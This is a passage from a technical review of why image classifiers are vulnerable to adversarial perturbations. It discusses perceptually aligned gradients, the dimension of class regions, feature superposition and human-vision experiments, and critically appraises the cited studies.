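Aligned gradients might be a side effect of training on attacked images. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust in another way. It averages a network's outputs $f$ over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)\big]$$

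This average changes gradually as the image changes, so one can compute an $L_2$ distance within which the label provably stays the same. In the main experiments, the underlying network was trained on images with random noise, not on adversarial examples.

Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet classifier with noise whose standard deviation was half the full brightness range. They then moved images a distance of up to 40 towards other classes, about 26 brightness steps per value if spread evenly. The altered images resembled the target classes, much as they do for adversarially trained networks. More noise, which makes a smoothed network more robust but less accurate, tended to produce one coherent object instead of scattered parts. Kaur and colleagues judged the images by eye and chose the loss that gave the more convincing pictures.

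Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, offer a numerical measure and a third route to robustness. They trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. For a small $L_\infty$ budget, the worst-case loss is roughly

$$L+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

so the penalty approximates the adversarial objective without any attacked images. A transformer trained this way kept 51.6% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 56.1% after adversarial training and 0% after standard training. The strength of the gradient at each pixel had a correlation of about +0.56 with the image's edges in both robust networks and −0.45 in the standard one, whose gradients were strongest in flat regions.

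So alignment does not require an adversary during training. But the penalty's effect depended on the activation function. In a ResNet-50, it gave 30.0% robust accuracy with a smooth activation function and 6.8% with ReLU. Min and Vidal's proofs also tie robustness to the activation function, but they keep the average-loss objective, which the penalty changes.

### Alignment at small training budgets

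A network can have perceptually aligned gradients and still be easy to fool. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Even at 1/255, the gradients looked like the image, and accuracy on unperturbed images was 90.95%, against 90.88% for a standard network. Under a ten-step attack at 8/255, the network trained at 1/255 had 4.5% accuracy, while the one trained at 8/255 had 47.4%.

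In *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, which extends the effect to networks that label every pixel, Sandoval-Segura (2022) takes this as a sign that aligned gradients do not guarantee robustness. That is true at the usual perturbation budget, but the network trained at 1/255 was still partly robust. It kept 34.3% accuracy at 4/255, where the standard network had almost none.

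Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget also improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. Networks trained on photographs of house numbers classified 54.0% of handwritten MNIST digits correctly after standard training and 76.0% after adversarial training with a budget of 1/255. Raising the budget to 8/255 lowered accuracy to 69.3%. Training with weak random noise reached 74.7%, so much of the benefit did not depend on an adversary.

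A theorem by Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, suggests why a tiny budget can change so much. They study a close relative of adversarial training for two-layer ReLU networks, as the data and width grow and the budget shrinks to zero at suitable rates. Among the classifiers with the lowest possible average loss, the trained networks approach one that minimises

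$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\big]+\alpha\,C(f)$$

where $C$ measures complexity through the size of the weights and $\alpha$ is a constant. The budget acts as a tie-breaker. When several classifiers predict equally well, even a slight preference for small gradients decides between them.

With $L_\infty$ attacks, that preference also favours gradients with few non-zero entries. The gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same length, but their absolute values add up to 7 and 5, so training favours (5, 0), which is zero at one pixel. This explains the clean look of the pictures without appealing to human perception. A sparse gradient need not highlight the pixels that a person would pick out.

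### Training for aligned gradients directly

If robust networks have aligned gradients because they use features that people recognise, then training a network to have aligned gradients might make it robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, added a term to the ordinary classification loss that compares the network's gradient for each class $t$ with a target direction $g(x,t)$:

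$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\sum_{t}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_\theta(x)_t,\;g(x,t)\big)\Big)$$

$f_\theta(x)_t$ is the network's score for class $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The classifier trains only on ordinary images. The new term constrains the gradient's direction but not its length, so it does not directly penalize large gradients.

Nobody has a list of correct gradients, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simplest targets point from the current image towards one arbitrary image of class $t$, towards the average image of that class, or towards the nearest image among a sample from it. A more principled target uses the score of a distribution, $\nabla_x\log p(x)$, which is the direction in which an image becomes more probable fastest. Diffusion models learn to estimate it. By Bayes' rule,

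$$\nabla_x\log p(t\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid t)-\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

so subtracting the general score from the score for frogs gives the direction that makes an image more frog-like. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training | No attack | $L_2$ budget 0.5 | $L_\infty$ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
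| Gradients towards class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients towards nearest image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, $L_2$ | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, $L_\infty$ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Every target produced substantial robustness, and the diffusion targets came close to adversarial training under $L_2$ attacks. On STL, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, the diffusion targets gave 43.5% accuracy under $L_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 4/255, compared with 28.3% for adversarial training, and ordinary accuracy was also higher. On CIFAR-100, they gave 29.3% accuracy under the $L_2$ attack, about the same as adversarial training. Raising $\lambda$ made the gradients look more like the target classes and the network more robust.

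Ganz and colleagues conclude that perceptually aligned gradients lead to robustness as well as result from it. Their results show that shaping a model's gradients makes it more robust, but the gradients' meaning to humans may not be the reason. An arbitrary photograph of a frog worked about as well as a target as the class average did, and better than the nearest image, even though a single photograph is a poor summary of what makes something a frog.

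An experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues strengthens this doubt. They trained a network so that its gradients for likely classes concentrated on the image's edges, and robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 rose from 0% to 35.0%. They take this as evidence that perceptual similarity causes robustness, but the edges are the same whichever class the gradient is for, so the target contains no information about how a cat differs from a dog. All these targets have large-scale structure that pixel noise lacks, and a network whose gradients have that structure may simply respond less to fine, scattered changes.

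### The off-manifold explanation

Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. The data manifold is an idealisation of that part, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A small step along the surface gives another plausible photograph, perhaps one in which an animal's ears are slightly longer, while a step off it adds something that photographs do not contain, such as static.

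Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that gradients look meaningful when a network is much less sensitive to steps off the surface than to steps along it. They prove that, for very small random noise, this is equivalent to the gradient lying along the surface. A small step $u$ changes the output by about $\nabla f\cdot u$, so if the gradient has no component off the surface, steps off the surface barely change the output.

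Robustness training penalizes sensitivity to both kinds of step in the same way, but the classification loss on photographs depends only on how the output varies along the surface. Suppose a gradient has a component of length 3 along the surface and one of length 4 off it. A penalty on the squared length adds 9 for the first and 16 for the second. Training can remove the off-surface component without losing accuracy on photographs, but shrinking the component along the surface makes the network less responsive to real differences between classes.

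This predicts that alignment should rise and then fall as training puts more weight on robustness. Srinivas and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 with several training methods at many strengths. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into fewer numbers and rebuilds it. They measured alignment as the similarity between the classifier's gradient and a diffusion model's score, using a similarity measure that matches human judgements well. The networks fell into three regimes:

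- With weak robustness, networks were accurate but still sensitive to changes off the surface, and their gradients looked noisy.
- With intermediate robustness, sensitivity off the surface had dropped while sensitivity along it had hardly changed. Alignment peaked here.
- With excessive robustness, networks also stopped responding to changes along the surface, so accuracy fell steeply and the gradients lost their resemblance to the score.

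Srinivas and colleagues call the intermediate regime "Bayes-aligned", after the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the best possible predictions given full knowledge of the distribution. They prove that this classifier's gradients lie along the part of the surface that carries information about the label, and hypothesise that such gradients are the perceptually aligned ones.

The hypothesis requires that the features distinguishing the classes be visible. This is not so in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem, which has many weak features. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiments suggest that photographs also contain faint patterns that help predict the label. The three regimes are well supported, but an autoencoder may well discard such patterns when it compresses an image. The autoencoder experiment would then count them as off the manifold even though they are predictive.

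### Recognisable features in standard networks

A standard network may have the features that people use even if its gradients look noisy. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) generated coherent pictures from ordinary CLIP models with no adversarial training. They wrote the picture as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and adjusted all the layers at once to match a description such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". They also shifted the picture randomly and added noise at each step. When they adjusted the pixels directly, the same models produced the usual meaningless patterns.

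The layers favour large-scale structure, so some of the realism comes from the method rather than the network. But the method contains no information about volcanoes, so that information must come from CLIP. Fort and Whitaker argue that the images matching a description include both natural pictures and noise-like ones, and that an unconstrained search finds the noise. They got slightly better pictures by using three models together, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

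This changes what we can infer about standard training from aligned gradients. At least some standard networks learn recognisable features, but sensitivity to much else dominates their gradients. Robust training may then work largely by suppressing that other sensitivity, without having to teach the network what a volcano looks like.

### How far the alignment goes

People decide which image changes are too small to matter, and people then judge whether the changes the network still responds to look meaningful. Some agreement between these judgements is built in, because a network that ignores invisible changes but still classifies well must respond to visible ones. But the limit on the size of the ignored changes does not specify what a dog looks like, so dog features in the network's gradients still show that it has learned something about dogs from its labelled photographs.

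Practical uses confirm that the gradients carry real information. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines attacks that reconstruct people's faces from a recognition network. More robust networks generally gave more recognisable gradients, and the gradients of adversarially trained networks traced the eyes, nose and mouth. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust networks to guide image changes that would alter a classifier's decision. Using gradients as explanations requires some caution, because someone can manipulate them without changing the predicted label, as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) notes.

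Tests of networks against recorded human judgements are more informative than hand-picked pictures. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports scores on BAPPS, a collection of human judgements about which of two distorted images looks closer to an original. Robust training moderately improved one CLIP model's score, from 69.1% to 74.1%.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied where robust networks draw the lines between classes. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two robust ImageNet classifiers to prefer different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be about 50%, because exactly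 one of the two classifiers agreed with the person on every picture. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more.

These pictures lie well outside the small neighbourhoods of photographs that adversarial training covers, and the objective doesn't directly constrain the network there. A gradient is also local, so it can point from a dog towards something cat-like even if the network's boundary between cats and dogs is in the wrong place. Salvatore and colleagues also found that the images robust networks assign to a class vary along the main directions of natural images only slightly more than expected by chance.

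Aligned gradients are good evidence about the training objective but weaker evidence about whether a network has learned the intended concept. Aggarwal and colleagues obtained them with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and no loss of ordinary accuracy, using neural networks, gradient descent and existing photographs. It is therefore hard to blame the noisy gradients of standard networks on the model family or a lack of photographs. The result fits the diagnosis that average loss is the wrong objective, but it does not establish the stronger claim that standard networks have failed to learn the intended concept, or that robust ones have learned it.

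## Measurements of how fragile and robust networks represent classes

A gradient describes how a network responds near one image. Two recent explanations of adversarial examples involve larger structures in the network, one being the set of all images that it confidently assigns to a class and the other the way it packs many features into one layer.

### The region assigned to a class

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class $c$ as every possible image to which the network gives that class a probability above a threshold $p_0$, usually 0.9:

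$$\{\,x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>p_0\,\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The researchers sampled the set because its members cannot be listed. Each sample starts as random noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent then raises the network's probability for the class until that probability passes the threshold.

Given up to a million samples, they estimated how many dimensions the set occupies. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along perpendicular directions:

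$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in a third, the variances are 1, 1 and 0, and the ratio is $(1+1+0)^2/(1^2+1^2+0^2)=2$. If there are two variances, 9 and 1, the ratio is $(9+1)^2/(9^2+1^2)$, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies in one direction. A second measure of dimension compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to its second-nearest. These distances become almost equal in high dimensions, and with this many samples the measure gives only a lower bound on dimension for the networks.

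| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Samples from a standard CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Samples from CLIP for "a photo of a cat", same size | 2,650 | at least 412 |

On ImageNet, samples from a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, while photographs of one class had about 20. Salvatore and colleagues infer that a network's class regions fill so much of image space that any photograph is close to all of them. An attacker then needs to change a photograph only slightly for the network to misclassify it.

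They support this with a calculation that treats a class region as an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in the cube of possible images. In any one coordinate, the squared gap between two random points averages 1/6. The ellipsoid can reduce this gap only in directions it extends along, so each missing dimension adds about 1/6 to its squared distance from a random image. That squared distance is about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions and falls to about 50 in their simulation when it has all 3,072.

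Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust networks had class regions with lower participation ratios. In one network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the samples looked like static. In another with 71% robust accuracy, the ratios were 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some of the samples were recognisable animals.

### Starting from noise

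The standard network's participation ratio of 3,060 may come from the random noise the sampler starts with rather than from the network. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The sampler stops at the threshold, which it reaches for standard networks after moving a squared distance close to zero, so the samples are still almost entirely noise. At ImageNet's image size, a million noise images would have a participation ratio of about 130,800, which is also close to the standard network's figure.

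Salvatore and colleagues also started the sampler from photographs, but only to compare distances. These distances were slightly shorter than those from noise and closely tracked them. If the team had computed participation ratios from these samples, a standard network's ratio would presumably have been close to that of the photographs themselves, since the sampler would hardly have changed the images.

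A test with CLIP raises the same doubt. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that CLIP scored as matching descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and, as a control, the meaningless string "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Both gave participation ratios above 135,000, with no statistically detectable difference, and all the samples looked like noise. The researchers take this as a sign that CLIP's regions are vast whatever the concept, but a measurement that mostly reflected its starting point would give the same result. The regions are also an odd stand-in for what CLIP treats as a bedroom. Photographs that match a simple description typically score about 0.3 for similarity, and white noise about 0.25, but membership requires 0.6, which would exclude most real photographs of bedrooms.

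The lower figures for robust networks are harder to dismiss, because the sampler moved a squared distance of up to about 600. That is more than the 512 that typically separates two random images, so little of the original noise can remain. But the 90% threshold is stricter for robust networks, which give correctly classified photographs a probability of only 60% to 70%, while standard networks often give at least 95%. This may make a robust network's region look smaller than it would at a comparable threshold.

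The trend across networks is also weaker support than it appears. When the sampler travels further, it replaces more of the noise, which by itself can lower the measured dimension, so the lower dimension and greater distance that Salvatore and colleagues treat as two successful predictions may not be independent. The evidence is also correlational, because the study didn't test whether directly reducing a network's dimension makes it more robust, and adversarial training could cause both changes. Robustness also doesn't require a low participation ratio at every stage, since the network with 43% robust accuracy had a frog region with a ratio of 3,016.

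### Dimension, volume and distance

Strictly speaking, any such region has all 3,072 dimensions if it contains at least one image and the network's output changes continuously, because a small enough change to that image in any direction keeps it above the threshold. The set of images that people would call cats also has all 3,072 dimensions, because a trace of static does not make a cat unrecognisable. The participation ratio measures how evenly a sample spreads across directions, so its value of 10 for photographs describes the pictures sampled, not everything a person would accept as a member of the class.

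The ten CIFAR-10 regions also cannot all fill most of the space, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so no image can be above 90% for two classes. They could still all be close to nearly every point, through concentration of measure. In a unit cube of any dimension, a region that covers 1% of the volume is within a distance of 1.9 of at least 99% of the cube. By comparison, two random images of CIFAR-10's size are typically 22.6 apart. A region's volume guarantees this closeness, and the participation ratio does not measure volume.

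The ellipsoid calculation also fails to explain how dimension makes small perturbations effective, because the distances it gives are too large. A perturbation at the usual budget of 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3, so even the full-dimensional ellipsoid, at a squared distance of 50, is too far away for it to reach. For an ellipsoid with 250 dimensions, the missing dimensions alone put it at a squared distance of 470. Yet attacks at 8/255 defeat the network with 71% robust accuracy on about 29% of test images. This is partly because an attacker only needs to make a wrong label the most probable, not raise its probability to 90%. Photographs and class regions are also not placed independently at random.

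These objections don't undermine the direct measurement of distance. With a tiny change to almost any noise image, an attacker can make a standard network confidently assign it to any chosen class. Minimizing average loss on photographs doesn't prevent this, because photographs never look like static. CLIP's training on captioned pictures doesn't prevent it either. This favours the view that training leaves most of image space unconstrained. It doesn't suggest that networks are too small. At least one robust network in the comparison has the same WideResNet-28-10 design as the standard one, so that design can be much more robust. But constraining a network's response to noise might not be enough, because the network could learn to give every noise image low confidence and still have adversarial examples right next to photographs.

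### Features that share dimensions

Gorton and Lewis attribute the vulnerability to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear, that a layer represents as a direction in its activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of testing superposition in tiny networks and found preliminary evidence of a link with adversarial examples.

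A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Features stored along nearly perpendicular directions interfere, meaning that activating one slightly activates others. If most features are absent from most inputs, few interfere at once, and the network can subtract a constant to remove the small false signals.

Suppose one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and the network discards any signal below 0.3. An ordinary input that activates two of the others at full strength adds a false signal of 0.2, which the network discards. An attacker who raises all 100 by just 0.05 adds $100\times0.05\times0.1=0.5$, which passes the threshold. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the vulnerability of linear classifiers in the same way, but with pixels instead of features. An attacker can do this at each layer, since false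 signals in one become inputs to the next. The theory may also explain why perturbations look like noise, since the features an attacker raises may have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in a small model where they could count the features exactly. The model receives 100 numbers, each representing one feature, compresses them into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct all 100:

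$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

The amount of overlap limits how sensitive each output can be. If the model represents all 100 features at equal strength and spreads them evenly over the 20 dimensions, the worst perturbation of a given length moves an output's pre-ReLU value $\sqrt{100/20} \approx 2.2$ times as far as it would with no overlap.

Researchers controlled superposition by varying how often each feature appeared in the data. When every feature was always present, a model gained nothing from representing more features than it had dimensions. The researchers trained 30 models, ranging from that case to one where each feature appeared a tenth of the time, and attacked them with perturbations a tenth as long as a typical input. As features became rarer, the models represented more of them and became easier to attack. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*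 (2026) reports that vulnerability in such models more than triples as superposition forms.

Changing how often features appear changes both the amount of superposition and the inputs used in the test. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should make a model harder to attack, because fewer of its outputs are active and able to respond. If so, the comparison understates the effect.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. Models trained on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs represented fewer features per dimension than standard models trained on equally sparse data, and were less vulnerable. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was twice as high in the standard model as in the robust one.

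Vulnerability depended on more than the amount of superposition. Adversarially trained models were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. Vulnerability also dropped sharply when models arranged features in opposite pairs, possibly because activating one member of a pair pushes the other below zero, where the ReLU removes the false signal.

### Signs of superposition in image classifiers

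The true features of a real classifier are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of a standard ResNet-18 and of ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with $L_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and approximates a layer's activations using only a few of its entries. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks contain less superposition, since a layer with fewer overlapping features should be easier to reconstruct.

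They write that they cannot think of another change that would lower the reconstruction error. One possible change is that robust networks ignore much of the fine variation in an image, so their activations may vary in fewer directions and be easier to compress, whether or not the remaining features overlap.

Attacked images also activated more dictionary entries, as the theory predicts. In the final stage of the network, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under projected gradient descent. But the one-step attack raised it only to 128. An autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might also use extra entries for many other kinds of unfamiliar input.

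These experiments change robustness and measure a proxy for superposition. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a ResNet and measure the effect on robustness, so their causal evidence that superposition creates vulnerability comes only from toy models. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends the work to vision transformers and concludes only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but may not be necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the transformer evidence consists of correlations between attacks and interference in the final classification layer, and does not come from features recovered inside the network.

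Transfer is harder for the theory to explain, because two networks could pack the same features in different ways. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* reports that correlations in the data affect the arrangement of features, which could lead separately trained networks to similar arrangements. The theory also needs some such similarity to explain the relabelling experiment, in which perturbations made against one network taught new networks about the real classes.

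### Neurons that do one job

Much of the case for superposition in real networks came from neurons that responded to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

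Cammarata's results on image classifiers bear more directly on Gorton and Lewis's theory. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early network that convinced many researchers of superposition, had seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones. This is not what one would expect if networks pack unrelated features together for lack of room. Attacking the improved network would be a useful test of the theory. If it proved as fragile as ordinary classifiers, neurons that combine unrelated concepts could not be the main reason for that fragility.

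In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates neurons in language models and what those neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to seemingly unrelated inputs, about the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes the word "John" for both. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

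*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single dominant function, though some do have several. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised its loss on ordinary text by only 2.9%. Lewis, who co-wrote the superposition paper, is also an author of this one. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply that tested 23 models, found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number of them.

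These findings weaken an important argument for superposition, but they do not rule out interference as a cause of adversarial examples. Under the theory, weak activations do little harm on ordinary inputs, and an attacker gains an advantage by aligning many of them. Switching them off on ordinary text does not test the effect of that alignment.

Mixed neurons and superposition are also different, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. With two neurons, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so features stored along them do not interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. A network can also have clean neurons and still superpose features elsewhere, which Linsefors (2026) expects of transformers in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Each MLP neuron in a transformer adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual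 stream, a running total that later layers read. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 of these neurons in each layer, but its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so the neurons' vectors have to overlap unless most of the neurons duplicate one another's meanings. Gorton and Lewis also applied their autoencoders to the running totals in ResNet-18 rather than to individual neurons inside its blocks, so clean neurons do not directly contradict their result.

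In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) questions the theory's more basic assumption that features are directions whose effects add up. Hewitt trained a single vector that pushed a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Two other vectors each pushed the model towards one task, but their sum pushed it towards an unrelated third task. If image classifiers behave similarly, the toy model's addition of features may be a poor guide to how attacks on them work.

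### Too little capacity or the wrong objective

In the toy model, the shortage of hidden units is part of the cause. With 100 units instead of 20, each feature could have its own dimension, and interference would be unnecessary. Linsefors makes the same point about networks large enough to work without compression. If the shortage were the whole explanation, larger networks should become robust under standard training, and the paradigm would not be misspecified.

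But Gorton and Lewis also made models more robust without adding units, by training them partly on attacked inputs. They describe standard training informally as minimising average interference between features, and adversarial training as minimising the worst case. An overlap that causes trouble only when many rare features occur together adds little to the average loss, so standard training favours packing in more features. Adversarial training favours this less, and the model represents fewer features. Gorton and Lewis conclude that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, a network of a given size can't be made robust without giving up some of its features.

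A larger network would avoid that drawback only if training used the extra capacity to separate features. Frei and colleagues' proof gives reason to doubt that it would, because on their clustered data gradient flow did not reach the robust network even with extra neurons. Small input changes add up there much as they do under superposition, even though the network has enough capacity. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* likewise suggests that superposition may be the main weakness where capacity is tight and a secondary one elsewhere, because an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation.

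## Comparisons with human and animal vision

Human vision is the usual evidence that adversarial vulnerability is avoidable, though it doesn't by itself show what is wrong with how networks learn. The strength of this evidence depends on how robust people are and whether human judgement is the right standard.

### Brief glimpses and slight preferences

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The adversarial perturbations came from ten convolutional networks, some with an added layer that imitates the eye's blurring. These perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.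 People could see the changes, but with unlimited time they generally still gave the original label.

Changes that large might cause mistakes just by degrading the picture. As a control, the team turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph, so it was equally strong but no longer lined up with the image. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on attacked images than on the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design and size, with an average rise in errors over the control of between 4 and 9 percentage points.

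In another test, neither option was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's target more often than chance for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbations did more than obscure the object.

Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why people with more time to look are not fooled. The brain's many feedback connections, which the attacked networks lack, may make people more robust. Or people may have weaknesses that perturbations designed for those networks don't exploit.

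Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used changes of only 2 to 16 brightness steps. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, for example one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They picked the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Even when the photograph showed something unrelated, such as an omelette, the answers leaned the way the networks' did, by 5 to 7 percentage points on average. At two brightness steps, people chose the version that matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A network not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%.

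Despite their slight preference, participants made relatively few errors when classifying single perturbed images, even at 16 steps. The experiment shows that people are weakly sensitive to some of the patterns that networks rely on, which fits Springer and colleagues' evidence that some fragile features are parts of recognisable objects. In a further experiment, 396 people tended to prefer perturbations made with transformers to those made with convolutional networks. The transformers' perturbations followed edges more closely.

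Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the effect on people is so much weaker. People learn from richer experience, which would point to gaps in networks' training data. They also use vision for many purposes, which would point to the training objective. Their brains have feedback connections and a grasp of three-dimensional objects, which would point to inductive bias. These experiments cannot distinguish between the explanations, because people differ from networks in all these ways at once.

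### Guessing a network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can predict the label a network gives an adversarial image. They ran eight online experiments, seven with 200 people and one with 400. Five used "fooling images", meaningless patterns that a network confidently classifies as familiar objects. When participants chose between the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

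Zhou and Firestone conclude that people and networks use some of the same visual features to match images with labels. They suggest that networks lack a distinction people make easily. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, but an ordinary classifier has to pick one of its labels.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reply that the 88% figure is misleading. A participant could count as agreeing with the network after matching it on two pictures out of 48, and about 45% of blindfolded people would do so. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels matched the network on half the pictures. The table gives their recalculated average agreement for six of the eight experiments.

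| Images | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns, random alternative | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, all labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns resembling television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a perturbed patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered textures | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

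Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were guessing from superficial clues. They showed 200 people ten fooling images, with four labels to choose from for each. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time on average, where chance is 25%. This fell to 28.5% when the other labels suited the picture about as well. For example, the network labels a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network was more than 99% confident in its labels even with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available. Another experiment used images that fooled at least nine of ten networks. With similarly plausible alternatives, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance, so images that transferred well between networks did not transfer to people.

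Some researchers conclude from fooling images that people and current networks categorise objects in fundamentally different ways. But a fooling image shows no object, so it has no correct label. Such images are better evidence of how networks behave on inputs very unlike photographs than of why they misclassify photographs.

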